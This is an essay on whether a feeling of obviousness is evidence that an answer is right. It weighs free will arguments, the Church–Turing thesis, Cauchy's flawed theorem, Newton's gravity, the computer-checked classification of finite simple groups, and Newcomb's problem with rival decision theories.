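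Schlick's distinction does not by itself explain how Ann could have acted otherwise. The usual explanation is the conditional analysis, which Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace from Hume in 1748 through G. E. Moore in 1912. On this analysis, "Ann could have raised her hand" means "Ann would have raised her hand if she had chosen to". This makes step 2 false, because even in a deterministic world, people might have acted differently if they had chosen differently. The analysis also gives sensible results. If Ann's arm were paralysed, she could not have raised it, because choosing to would have made no difference. Ayer used a similar test to separate kleptomaniacs from ordinary thieves, since a kleptomaniac would steal even if he resolved not to.

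This fits the way people make excuses. Watson imagines a member of a nudist club who stays dressed at dinner. If the others complained, it would be a joke to reply that determinism had made it impossible to undress.

Campbell writes that Schlick was "very sure indeed", and that later philosophers mentioned the problem in a "slightly bored" tone, as if someone had already dealt with it. By 1951 the verification principle was no longer regarded as an established truth, but many of those who had relied on it still treated the old problems as gone. Schlick's point about laws did not depend on the principle. But Campbell thought this point missed people's worry that unbroken causation seems to imply that nobody could have acted otherwise.

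Campbell also attacked Schlick's account of responsibility, on which we hold people responsible when punishment or reward could improve their future motives. Punishing a dog for stealing chops may improve its motives, but we don't hold the dog morally responsible. We also hold dead people responsible, although we can't punish them. And we make allowances for a criminal's terrible childhood without asking whether it made him harder to reform.

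### A missed putt and a bowl of red candy

The conditional analysis had its own counterexamples. In a 1956 lecture, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. He can't mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try. The golfer seems to have had the ability even though the conditional is false. A defender might reply that having an ability only requires succeeding most of the time, but the original analysis did not include that qualification.

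Other critics argued that the conditional can be true when the ability is missing. The best-known version of this argument comes from Chisholm's *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964). Perhaps Ann would have raised her hand if she had chosen to, but she was unable to choose to. In that case she was unable to raise her hand. Compatibilists could reply that she would have chosen differently if she had wanted to, but the critic can then ask whether she was able to want to.

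Keith Lehrer made the point with the example of someone who is offered a bowl of candy but has a pathological aversion to small red candies, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. Nothing would prevent this person from taking one if they chose to, but the aversion makes choosing it impossible. Bruce Aune defended the simple conditional analysis in an exchange that Watson reprints, arguing that Chisholm's objection exploits an ambiguity in "can" and that Lehrer's begs the question. Few were persuaded, and Kittle (2015), in *Free will and the ability to do otherwise*, describes the analysis's failure as the consensus view.

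Like Church's attack on Ayer, these examples refute a definition without settling whether its defenders were right about the larger question. Lehrer remained a compatibilist for other reasons, but Schlick's followers could no longer say that the answer was too obvious to discuss.

### The Consequence Argument

Peter van Inwagen then offered an argument for incompatibilism meant to bypass the dispute about "if she had chosen". In outline, he argued that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the distant past. Neither is up to us, so our acts aren't up to us either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) sets out the formal version from his 1983 book, *An Essay on Free Will*.

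Let H describe the complete state of the world at some time before any people existed, let L state all the laws of nature, and let P be any truth, such as "Ann does not raise her hand". "N p" means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. Van Inwagen uses two rules:

- **Alpha:** if p is logically necessary, then N p.
- **Beta:** if N p, and N (if p then q), then N q.

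Alpha is hard to dispute, since nobody has a choice about logic. Beta, the transfer rule, carries the lack of choice from one truth to another. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether all life ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether all life ends.

| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Necessarily, if H and L, then P | Determinism |
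| 2 | Necessarily, if H, then (if L, then P) | Logic, from 1 |
| 3 | N (if H, then (if L, then P)) | Alpha, from 2 |
| 4 | N H | Nobody has a choice about the distant past |
| 5 | N (if L, then P) | Beta, from 3 and 4 |
| 6 | N L | Nobody has a choice about the laws |
| 7 | N P | Beta, from 5 and 6 |

Because P can be any truth, nobody ever has a choice about anything if determinism is true.

Some compatibilists immediately rejected Beta. If having a choice means that trying would make things go differently, then steps 4 and 6 are true, because trying to change the past or the laws would achieve nothing. But step 7 is false, because Ann would have raised her hand if she had tried. Incompatibilists replied that Beta was more plausible than any such account of ability. Each side rejected the other's claim because it found its own more obvious.

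### An untossed coin

In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is invalid. They first used Alpha and Beta to derive a rule called agglomeration: if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about "p and q". The derivation starts from the logical truth "if p, then (if q, then p and q)". By Alpha, nobody has a choice about this truth, and applying Beta twice gives agglomeration.

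Suppose that nobody tosses a certain fair coin, although someone could have. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q be "the coin does not land tails". Nobody can make a fair coin land heads or make it land tails, so nobody has a choice about p or about q. But someone could have made "p and q" false by tossing the coin. Agglomeration therefore fails, and since Alpha seems valid, Beta must be the invalid rule.

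Van Inwagen accepted this, a rare case of a philosopher putting on record both how sure he had been and that he was wrong. *How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann 2025) quotes his later admission that he gives a revised rule "a rather lower subjective probability than the near certainty" he once had about the original. In 1983 he could not think of any accepted rule from which Beta followed, so he relied on examples and on how plausible Beta seemed.

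*Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the refutation depends on a disputed view of claims about what would have happened. On Robert Stalnaker's theory of such claims, either the coin would have landed heads if tossed, or it would have landed tails. If it would have landed heads, then someone could have done something that would have made p false, so arguably people did have a choice about p. The counterexample works only if there is no fact about how the coin would have landed.

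Van Inwagen's main repair was to change the meaning of N. He now calls a truth untouchable if nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they did it, the truth might have been false. If someone had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, so p is not untouchable and the counterexample fails. Other philosophers changed the rule instead, so that it transfers the lack of choice only to what follows by necessity. Combining the two repairs gives a shorter argument:

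1. "H and L" is untouchable.
2. Necessarily, if H and L, then P.
3. Therefore, P is untouchable.

Pruss (2014) points out that the new rule provably follows from a reasonable account of statements about what would happen, so one need not accept it on intuition. Hausmann extends this result to van Inwagen's own rule, but leaves open whether the past and the laws are untouchable in the new sense. David Lewis's reply casts doubt on the premise that they are.

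### What Ann would have changed

Lewis replied to van Inwagen in 1981. If determinism is true and Ann had raised her hand, then either the past or the laws would have been different. This makes it sound as if a compatibilist must credit Ann with the power to change history or break a law of nature. Lewis distinguishes two claims:

- Ann was able to do something such that, if she had done it, the past or the laws would have been different.
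- Ann was able to do something that would have caused the past or the laws to be different.

The second claim is incredible, but compatibilists need only the first. An everyday comparison shows the difference. If Ann had taken an umbrella this morning, the forecast would have been for rain, but taking the umbrella would not have caused the forecast.

Philosophers also disagree about what would have been different if Ann had raised her hand. On Lewis's theory, the past would have been the same until shortly before her decision, when a slight difference in the laws would have let events take another course. On a rival theory, the laws would have been the same and the past would have differed all the way back to the Big Bang. On either theory, "H and L" would have been false, so if Ann was able to raise her hand, "H and L" was not untouchable. The repaired argument has a better rule than the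 original, but a compatibilist now has a specific reason to deny its first premise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's article concludes that Lewis defeats the argument that compatibilists must believe in incredible powers, but that even the first claim is hard to believe. We think the past and the laws limit what we can do. This favours compatibilism if it means only that we cannot cause them to change, and incompatibilism if it means that we can do only what fits them exactly as they are. Philosophers still disagree about which reading is right.

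Both sides are still developing their arguments. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, defends the idea that our freedom is the "freedom to add to the given past". Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends Lewis on one point but argues that his view of laws cannot rule out that people are able to perform miracles. To fix this, she proposes a "broadly conditional account of abilities", which descends from the analysis that Austin, Chisholm and Lehrer had attacked.

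### Yudkowsky's planning program

Yudkowsky thinks that arguing for any of these positions misses the point. In *Dissolving the Question*, he sets readers the exercise of giving a "stack trace" of the debate. Programmers use this term for a record of the steps a program was carrying out. The exercise rules out arguing that free will exists, that it doesn't, that it is compatible with determinism, or that the question is meaningless. It also rules out saying that believing in free will helped our ancestors survive, because that would explain why people have the belief but not how their minds produce it.

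Three months later he published his own solution, *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008). It starts with a simple planning program that has a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions. The program labels each state it finds a way to reach as "reachable", and continues until it has labeled the goal. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco and from there to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley reachable. The program must count its basic actions as reachable from the outset, or it would have nothing to plan with. It must also work out what would follow from each action before selecting one, even if its code guarantees which one it will select.

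Yudkowsky proposes that human brains do something similar, and that the label "reachable" feels from the inside like "I could do that". Brains also have a label for states they have ruled out as impossible. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they take it to mean that every action except one is impossible, which clashes with their sense that several are reachable. But these labels are part of how the brain plans, not properties of the world. Someone who would never want to jump off a cliff can still truthfully say "I could jump if I wanted", even if it is physically impossible that they will.

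*Thou Art Physics* (2008) addresses another source of the problem, which is that people unconsciously picture "me" and "physics" as rival causes of the future, so that whatever physics determines is outside their control. Yudkowsky replies that a person is part of physics. It makes no sense to ask whether a hand or its fingers and palm picked something up, but the same point is harder to see for thoughts and atoms because nobody can visualise how atoms make up a thought. He calls his view "Requiredism" because he thinks choice and control require a world that is at least partly deterministic.

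The computer scientist John McCarthy had a similar idea. His *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002) attributes the sensation of free will to a deterministic mechanism that considers several options and can observe itself doing so. The agreement makes the explanation more plausible, but both men came to it from artificial intelligence, and neither essay rests on experiments with people. *Solution to the free will homework problem* presents a different algorithm, which a local discussion group came up with when it tried the exercise. This algorithm answers "Could X have happened?" by searching through possible histories, and the group writes that it is much less sure how closely the algorithm resembles human thinking. More than one mechanism could produce the same intuition, so a step-by-step account can seem complete and still describe the wrong mechanism.

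### Does explaining the feeling answer van Inwagen?

On the face of it, Yudkowsky's account doesn't answer van Inwagen's argument, because none of the argument's seven steps mentions a feeling of freedom. Van Inwagen could accept everything Yudkowsky says about planning and conclude that it explains why people would believe they were free even if they weren't. Yudkowsky's phrase "if I wanted" also resembles the conditional analysis, so Lehrer's example applies. If a person cannot bear red candy, their brain may well label taking a piece as reachable, but we would still say that they can't take one.

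"Requiredism" goes beyond explaining a feeling, and is open to ordinary objections. Choosing for reasons may need an orderly world, but laws that make some choices more probable than others would also provide order. The philosopher Robert Kane argues that a person's reasons can cause a choice without guaranteeing it. Whether that gives people enough control is another old dispute, which Yudkowsky skips over when he contrasts lawful physics with "utter chaos".

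The best reply on Yudkowsky's behalf is that his explanation undermines the evidence for van Inwagen's premises. Our belief that nobody has a choice about the past or the laws comes from how we use "choice" when we make decisions. A planner holds the past and the laws fixed and varies only the action. In that sense, Ann has no choice about the past or the laws but does have a choice about her hand. The Consequence Argument applies this ordinary notion to the world as seen from outside, where determinism allows only one action given that past and those laws. If the intuition that Ann lacks a choice comes from mixing these two points of view, we should give it little weight, much as we stop trusting a visual illusion once we know what causes it.

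This reply has force even if it leaves some details unsettled, because it gives compatibilists a reason to prefer their reading of "able". Earlier, they had mostly just insisted on that reading.

However, the strength of the reply depends on the psychology behind it. The reply also works better against the original Beta, which rested on intuition, than against the repaired rule, which Pruss and Hausmann derive from a logic that many compatibilists accept.

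Yudkowsky's account also has a gap by his own standard, which requires that the pieces of an explanation not be confusing themselves. His planner has to work out what would follow from actions it will not choose. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a later paper from MIRI, treats this as an unsolved problem. A deterministic procedure will select exactly one action, so it is unclear what would happen if it selected another. Lewis and his critics faced much the same problem when they argued about what would have been different if Ann had raised her hand.

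### Satisfied people with incompatible answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia's article divides the possible views into three. Compatibilists hold that free will could exist in a deterministic world. Incompatibilists hold that it could exist, but only in a world that is not deterministic. "Impossibilists" hold that beings like us could not have it in any world. If everyone means the same thing by "free will", exactly one of these views is true.

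People have nevertheless felt that more than one of these answers settled the problem. Schlick thought it disappeared once one saw that causes do not compel. Pruss, on the other side, titled a paper *Incompatibilism Proved*. In the comments under *Thou Art Physics*, one reader accepts determinism, says he makes his own decisions, and "really doesn't see an issue". Another thinks free will by definition requires a mind outside physics, and compares people who believe in free will to those who put the earth at the centre of the universe. At most one of these incompatible answers can be right, so at least some of these people are confident in a false one.

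Shabo explains in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that van Inwagen regards free will as a mystery despite his own argument. Van Inwagen is convinced that free will is incompatible with determinism, but he cannot see how undetermined choices could be free either. By Yudkowsky's test, this puzzlement shows that he has not dissolved the question, though it doesn't show that his argument is unsound, because he never claimed to have removed the puzzle.

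Some of the disagreement may be only apparent. Many philosophers now use "free will" to mean whatever control moral responsibility requires, while others mean the ability to do otherwise. Schlick's distinction may have freed some readers from the idea that laws of nature compel them, and Yudkowsky's essays may have stopped others from picturing physics as competing with them. Those readers could be right that their own question is gone but wrong to think it was the one van Inwagen asked.

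## Answers that held: computability, and gravity, which never felt obvious

Some answers that felt final have lasted. In the 1930s, logicians asked what people can calculate by following a fixed procedure. They had many examples, such as long multiplication, but no definition, and more examples would not have given them one. Nearly all logicians still accept their answer, the Church–Turing thesis, about ninety years later.

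The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes what they meant by a procedure. It has a finite number of exact instructions and gives the result in a finite number of steps, and a person can carry it out with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. The vagueness of "without ingenuity" hardly matters for showing that a procedure exists, because one can simply produce it. But to prove that a problem has no procedure, one needs a definition that covers every procedure anyone might invent. The most famous case was David Hilbert's decision problem. Hilbert asked for a procedure to determine whether any given formula is provable in a standard system of logic, and he expected that there was one.

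### Church's proposal and Gödel's doubts

Alonzo Church developed the lambda calculus, an exact notation in which one calculates by repeated substitution. His student Stephen Kleene found that it could express one kind of calculation after another. Kleene writes in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* that people came "quite unexpectedly" to accept it as a description of everything calculable. In 1936, Church's *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* proposed defining "effectively calculable" as whatever this notation can express. Church and Kleene had proved that this was equivalent to recursiveness, another exact notion, which Kurt Gödel had developed from a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand.

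Church reported in a 1935 letter that Gödel regarded the proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and Gödel also doubted that his own notion covered every case. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) point out in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church’s Thesis* that logicians had been wrong about this before. For some years, a narrower class called the primitive recursive functions had seemed to include everything calculable. The class contains addition, multiplication (repeated addition), powers (repeated multiplication), and every further operation formed by repeating the previous one. In 1928, Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that in effect moves one operation up this sequence each time its input grows by one. Anyone can calculate it by rote, given enough time, but it grows faster than every function in the class.

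In a 1936 paper reprinted in Epstein and Carnielli's *Turing and Post on Computability* (1989), the logician Emil Post argued that Church had disguised a substantial claim about human abilities as a definition, and that doing so "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Post preferred to call the claim a working hypothesis.

### Turing's human calculator

Alan Turing's paper of the same year started from a person doing sums. At the time, a "computer" was someone who did this for a living. Turing asked which features of the work were essential, and gave roughly this answer:

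1. The person writes symbols on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. A single long strip of squares would do just as well.
2. There are only finitely many different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart.
3. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at a time, and can move only a limited distance to look at new ones. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
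4. The symbols in view and the person's state of mind together determine what the person does next. Only finitely many states of mind matter.
5. Longer operations can be split into simple ones that change at most one symbol.

A machine with a paper tape can do everything on this list. It needs one internal setting for each state of mind, and a finite table of what to do for each combination of setting and symbols. A simpler machine, called a Turing machine, reads and moves one square at a time, and can do the same work in more steps. If the list is right, a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by rote.

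The step from states of mind to machine settings may seem suspicious, so Turing offered a way to avoid it. If the person takes a break after every step and forgets everything, they must leave themselves a note that explains how to do the next step and write the next note. The note replaces the state of mind, and it is just more symbols on paper.

Turing's analysis convinced Gödel, who called it correct "beyond any doubt". He later treated the answer as obvious in retrospect, saying it was "absolutely impossible" that anyone who understood the question and knew Turing's definition would choose a different concept. Church also said that Turing's version made the match with the ordinary notion "evident immediately".

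However, Turing proved that his machines calculate exactly the same functions as Church's notation. Gödel had therefore been thoroughly dissatisfied with a correct answer and then certain of an equivalent one. The argument had changed, since Church had shown that his notation covered many cases and Turing explained why it should cover all of them. Gödel seems to have sensed correctly whether he had been given a reason, but his earlier dissatisfaction was a poor guide to whether Church was right.

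### Support for the thesis besides its appeal

Turing was less certain than Gödel. He wrote that all arguments for the thesis were bound to be "appeals to intuition, and for this reason rather unsatisfactory mathematically". But by mid-century, logicians had other evidence.

One kind of evidence was the agreement between definitions. Post, working independently of Turing, imagined a worker who moves along a row of boxes and marks or erases them. Others described calculation using rules for rewriting strings of letters, or machines with numbered registers. All these definitions turned out to define the same functions. Dershowitz and Gurevich consider this weak evidence, and quote the logician Georg Kreisel's question, "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" Two equivalent statements can both be false. The agreement does show that the concept does not depend on the details of anyone's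 notation, which was not true of the primitive recursive functions.

Church and Turing each proved that no method of the kind they had defined could solve Hilbert's decision problem, so if the thesis is true, no procedure of any kind can. Hilbert and Ackermann had written in their 1928 textbook that such a procedure was to be expected, and they cut the sentence from the 1938 edition. Gödel used Turing's definition to extend his incompleteness theorem to every consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic. These results depend on the thesis for their full meaning, so they don't prove it. But they made it easier to refute, because a rote procedure for any problem that Turing machines provably cannot solve would be a counterexample, though nobody has found one.

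Dershowitz and Gurevich regard Turing's analysis as by far the strongest evidence, but they think some of its details are open to doubt. It is not certain, for example, that every structure people might use in a calculation can be written as a string of symbols. They therefore replaced the human calculator with four postulates:

- A calculation is a sequence of states.
- Each state is a mathematical structure, and it makes no difference what its elements are called.
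- A fixed, finite description governs every step.
- At the start, only operations that are undeniably computable are available.

They proved from these postulates that every numerical function calculated in this way is recursive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is not quite Church's thesis, because the theorem does not mention effective calculability. One still has to judge whether the postulates describe every procedure a person could follow. Ramsey had similarly complained that Wittgenstein had moved a difficulty instead of removing it. But moving the difficulty was useful in this case, because anyone who doubts the thesis now has to say which of four short postulates is false.

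The thesis Turing argued for concerns what a person can calculate by rote, but some writers have also stretched it to machines, citing the agreement between definitions as evidence that no machine could calculate more. The definitions were all attempts to describe human procedures, so their agreement doesn't show what machines can't do. Logicians can even describe an imaginary machine that does more, because it takes half as long over each step as over the one before and so completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. The success of Turing's analysis doesn't settle whether the laws of physics allow any machine to calculate more than his.

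### The successes on Soares's list

In the MIRI update, Soares supports the idea of deconfusion with several historical cases besides infinity. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic phenomena, guided by an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed that intuition in three lines of mathematics. Archimedes did useful work in calculus by intuition nearly two thousand years before others formalized it. In a footnote, Soares adds Augustin-Louis Cauchy's overhaul of real analysis, the theory behind calculus.

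These answers held, but not always because they felt right. In 1877, Georg Cantor proved that a line contains as many points as a square. "I see it, but I don't believe it," he wrote to Richard Dedekind, whom he had asked to check the proof. Dedekind had already found a gap in an earlier version. Archimedes said that the intuitive method that led him to his results was not a demonstration, and he then proved them by stricter means.

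Maxwell could check his theory numerically. In the early 1860s, he used electrical measurements to calculate how fast waves should travel through the medium he imagined, the ether, and got about 310,700 kilometres per second. The best measurement of the speed of light at the time was about 314,900. Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves in the laboratory a quarter of a century later. Physicists eventually gave up the ether, which many had found the easiest part of the theory to picture, but kept the equations.

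### Cauchy's false theorem

Cauchy belongs on the list because his 1821 textbook, *Cours d'analyse*, did much to replace vague talk about infinitely small quantities with usable definitions of limits and continuity. The same book contains a theorem that, as mathematicians now read it, is false. Cauchy claimed that if an infinite sum of continuous functions (roughly, those whose graphs have no jumps) has a definite value at every point, then the sum is also continuous.

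The argument is persuasive. The infinite sum is its first n terms plus a remainder. The first n terms add up to a continuous function, so a tiny change in x changes their total only slightly. If n is large, the remainder is tiny both before and after the change. The whole sum therefore changes only slightly, so it has no jumps.

In 1826, the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel pointed out that the theorem "suffers exceptions" and gave this one:

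sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − (sin 4x)/4 + …

Every term is a smooth wave. For any x between −π and π, the sum equals x/2, so it approaches π/2, or about 1.57, as x gets close to π. But at π itself every term is 0, and so is the sum. The graph therefore jumps. Adding up the terms near π shows where Cauchy's argument fails:

| Distance of x below π | First 10 terms | First 100 terms | First 1,000 terms | Whole sum |
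|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 1.61 | 1.51 | 1.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.57 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At each point, the remainder becomes tiny if one takes enough terms. But the number needed grows without limit as x approaches π, so no single n works for all the points nearby, and Cauchy's argument requires one that does. Mathematicians identified the missing condition, now called uniform convergence, in the 1840s, and Cauchy published a corrected theorem in 1853. Some historians think he had always meant something stricter, but even if he had, his original wording misled good mathematicians.

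Mathematicians already knew of sums like Abel's series when Cauchy wrote, so anyone who thought to compare them with his theorem could have found the counterexample. Cauchy presented his definitions and his false theorem in the same book with the same confidence, but Soares mentions only the success in his footnote.

### Gravity

Isaac Newton's law of gravitation succeeded without feeling obvious. In the *Principia* (1687), Newton proposed that every piece of matter attracts every other with a force that weakens as the square of the distance, but he did not explain how the Sun could pull on the Earth across empty space. Christiaan Huygens, one of the leading physicists of the time, wrote to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz in 1690 that the principle of attraction seemed absurd. Leibniz thought that such a force would be a perpetual miracle. Newton himself wrote in 1693 that the idea of matter acting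 at a distance with nothing in between was "so great an absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it.

Huygens accepted that some inverse-square force held the planets in their orbits, but not Newton's claim that all particles of matter attract one another. The disagreement affected the predicted shape of the Earth, which bulges at the equator because it spins. Newton calculated that the Earth is wider at the equator than from pole to pole by about one part in 230, and Huygens by one part in 578. Newton's figure, which assumed that the Earth had the same density throughout, was closer to the true one of about one in 298. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of the position Urbain Le Verrier had calculated using Newton's law. By the end of the century, one of the law's few known failures was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

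The critics were partly right. In Albert Einstein's theory of 1915, which explained the drift, changes in gravity travel at the speed of light instead of acting instantly across space. But Huygens and Leibniz had wanted to explain gravity by streams of invisible matter, and that idea failed. They were right to take their discomfort as a sign that something remained to be explained, but wrong to take it as a reason to doubt that attraction was universal. Newton treated these as separate questions, and wrote in 1713 that he had not been able to discover the cause of gravity.

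Action at a distance, which had seemed absurd to Newton, later became familiar without any new explanation. By the early nineteenth century, many physicists had come to think of it as the normal form for a law of nature, and tried to explain electricity and magnetism the same way. Faraday's idea that forces act through the space between objects was better, but it struck them as strange, partly because they were so used to action at a distance.

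A reader of Yudkowsky's *Dissolving the Question* objected to his "unmistakable feeling" on similar grounds. It seems to us that the electromagnetic theory of light explained what light is, but people did not immediately feel that it had. Lord Kelvin, for example, said in 1884 that he could not "get" the theory because he could not build a mechanical model of it. The reader found it hard to tell whether people who are dissatisfied with an answer have not reached the root of the problem or are not yet used to the answer.

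Another reader replied that someone who has dissolved a question might still answer it wrongly. This protects the claim by narrowing it. If Yudkowsky's feeling shows only that a person is no longer confused about what is being asked, then Newton's unease doesn't count against the claim, but the feeling is also little evidence that the person's answer is true.

### Which answers get remembered

Two alignment researchers, Richard Ngo and Adam Shimi, disagreed about whether great insights looked compelling when they were new. Ngo proposed that someone who has made an important breakthrough should be able to explain the key idea in an intuitively compelling way. Listeners don't have to be persuaded that it solves the problem, but they should readily see that it would be a major insight if true. Ngo's examples included Einstein's idea that time is relative and the main insights of Darwin, Newton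 and Gödel. Ngo thought most proposals for aligning AI failed this test.

Ngo suggested Turing machines as perhaps the best counterexample. Even after Turing explained the whole construction, a listener could reasonably wonder whether it was more than a complicated mess, especially before seeing it do anything useful. Shimi replied that Ngo was applying a double standard by judging Darwin and Einstein by their mature theories and Turing by an unfinished one. Shimi expected most great discoveries, traced back far enough, to depend on steps that looked wrong or unpromising at the time. An answer also tends to become more compelling to people who work within the way of thinking it created. Ngo answered that Darwin and Einstein had their central insights long before they finished their theories, decades before in Darwin's case, but welcomed the point that mistakes can be productive.

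Neither Ngo nor Shimi had a systematic sample. Gödel's reaction suggests that Ngo underestimated how quickly Turing's argument could convince an expert, while the reaction to Newton supports Shimi. But even if Ngo is right about every case, a list of great discoveries contains only ideas that turned out to be true or at least fruitful. Because of this selection effect, the list can't show how often false answers feel compelling. It may indicate how often true ones do, but even that is unreliable if people describe them as they look now, after generations of teaching.

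One way to avoid the selection effect is to check a whole body of work, including the parts that nobody celebrates. Mathematicians now have a very large example in the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The project's leaders declared the proof finished in the early 1980s, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with more than a thousand pages of new argument.

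Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof. Over 24 days, the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the argument into about 43 million lines of code for Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A more important one was in a published proof of a key result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found the problem and used a different argument. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

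The experts were therefore right to be confident in the classification, even though they were wrong to be confident in some of the particular arguments. This is encouraging, but it comes from a field where people write down their reasons in enough detail for others to find the gaps. The check also confirms only that the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms. That is nearly all anyone wants to know about finite groups, but von Neumann's proof could have passed the same check and still misled physicists about hidden variables.

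## Newcomb's problem and updateless decision theory

Mathematicians could have a computer check every step of the classification of finite simple groups, but nobody has a comparable check for decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. Philosophers often test a theory of choice by asking whether its advice seems right in particular cases, but in the most famous case, Newcomb's problem, people confidently give opposite answers.

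The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in box B only if the forecast was that the player would take box B alone.

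| Choice | If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average with a 99% accurate predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Taking only box B has the higher average payoff. A player who does so gets the million unless the predictor was wrong, and so averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A player who takes both usually finds box B empty, and averages 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. But the predictor has already either filled box B or left it empty, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than box B alone. Philosophers therefore say that taking both boxes "dominates" taking only box B.

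Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes Nozick on trying the problem on friends and students: "To almost everyone it is perfectly clear and obvious what should be done." But they divided almost evenly over what that was, and many thought the other half was "just being silly". If one of the answers is correct, false answers felt obvious to these people about as often as true ones, which would put the likelihood ratio of the feeling close to 1. Nozick was giving an impression rather than a count, but few conceptual problems offer even this much evidence about how often false answers feel obvious.

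Nozick later read the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers trying to solve the problem. He reports in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) that 89 would take only box B and 37 would take both. The other 22 suggested cheating or thought the set-up was impossible. Nozick wanted an explanation of why one of the two arguments is defective. Many one-boxers offered one, objecting that dominance applies only if the choice is no evidence about what box B contains, but Nozick had already considered and rejected this reply. Many other one-boxers just worked out the averages and saw no problem. Two-boxers hardly tried to say where the one-boxers had gone wrong. Yudkowsky's warning about free will therefore applies to them, because they were satisfied with their own argument without explaining why anyone believes the other.

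By the 1990s, Nozick thought both arguments deserved some weight. Slate reports his observation that even firm two-boxers will leave box A behind if it holds only $1, and nearly all one-boxers will take both if it holds $900,000. By the dominance argument, taking both boxes is better whatever the amount. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking box B alone has the higher average payoff until box A holds $980,000. People who switch at $1 or $900,000 are therefore not fully following either argument, however obvious one of them seemed at $1,000.

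### Good news and good effects

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that a person would be happiest to learn they had taken. In Newcomb's problem, it recommends taking only box B, because learning that one had done so would mean that the box was almost certainly full. Critics object that an action can be good news without causing anything good. Nozick imagined a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its carriers in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The man would rather go to graduate school than play professional baseball, but choosing graduate school would be evidence that he has the gene. It would be absurd to choose baseball for this reason, because he cannot change who his father was. Some defenders reply that the theory does not actually recommend baseball, or that such cases would have to be very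 unusual.

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, treating whatever the action cannot influence as fixed. It therefore recommends that the man go to graduate school and that Newcomb's player take both boxes. Its followers accept that they will probably leave with $1,000 while one-boxers leave with a million, and say that the predictor rewards irrational people. But as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory*, a causal decision theorist who heard about the game in advance would sign a binding contract to take one box, because signing before the prediction would influence it. The contract would prevent them from following the theory's later recommendation to take both boxes.

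### One rule for several puzzles

In 2009, members of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky had just founded, were looking for an alternative to both theories. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a calculation. A good predictor must have done much the same calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the player and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, they will give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. The player should therefore consider what would follow from each possible output of the calculation. If the output is "one box", the predictor got the same output, and box B is full.

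Wei Dai went further in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which introduced what others soon called updateless decision theory. In this theory, an agent chooses a policy, which is a plan that specifies an action for everything it might observe. It picks the policy with the best average result according to the beliefs it had before observing anything, and then sticks to it. In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed function and chooses the output that would lead to the best result. In their preferred version, that output is also a policy.

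Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) illustrates the difference between choosing an action and choosing a policy. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid $100 had it landed tails. If it lands tails, Omega asks for the $100. Suppose it has landed tails, and Omega will never come back. Paying now means losing $100 for nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 on average, compared with $0 for a policy of refusing.

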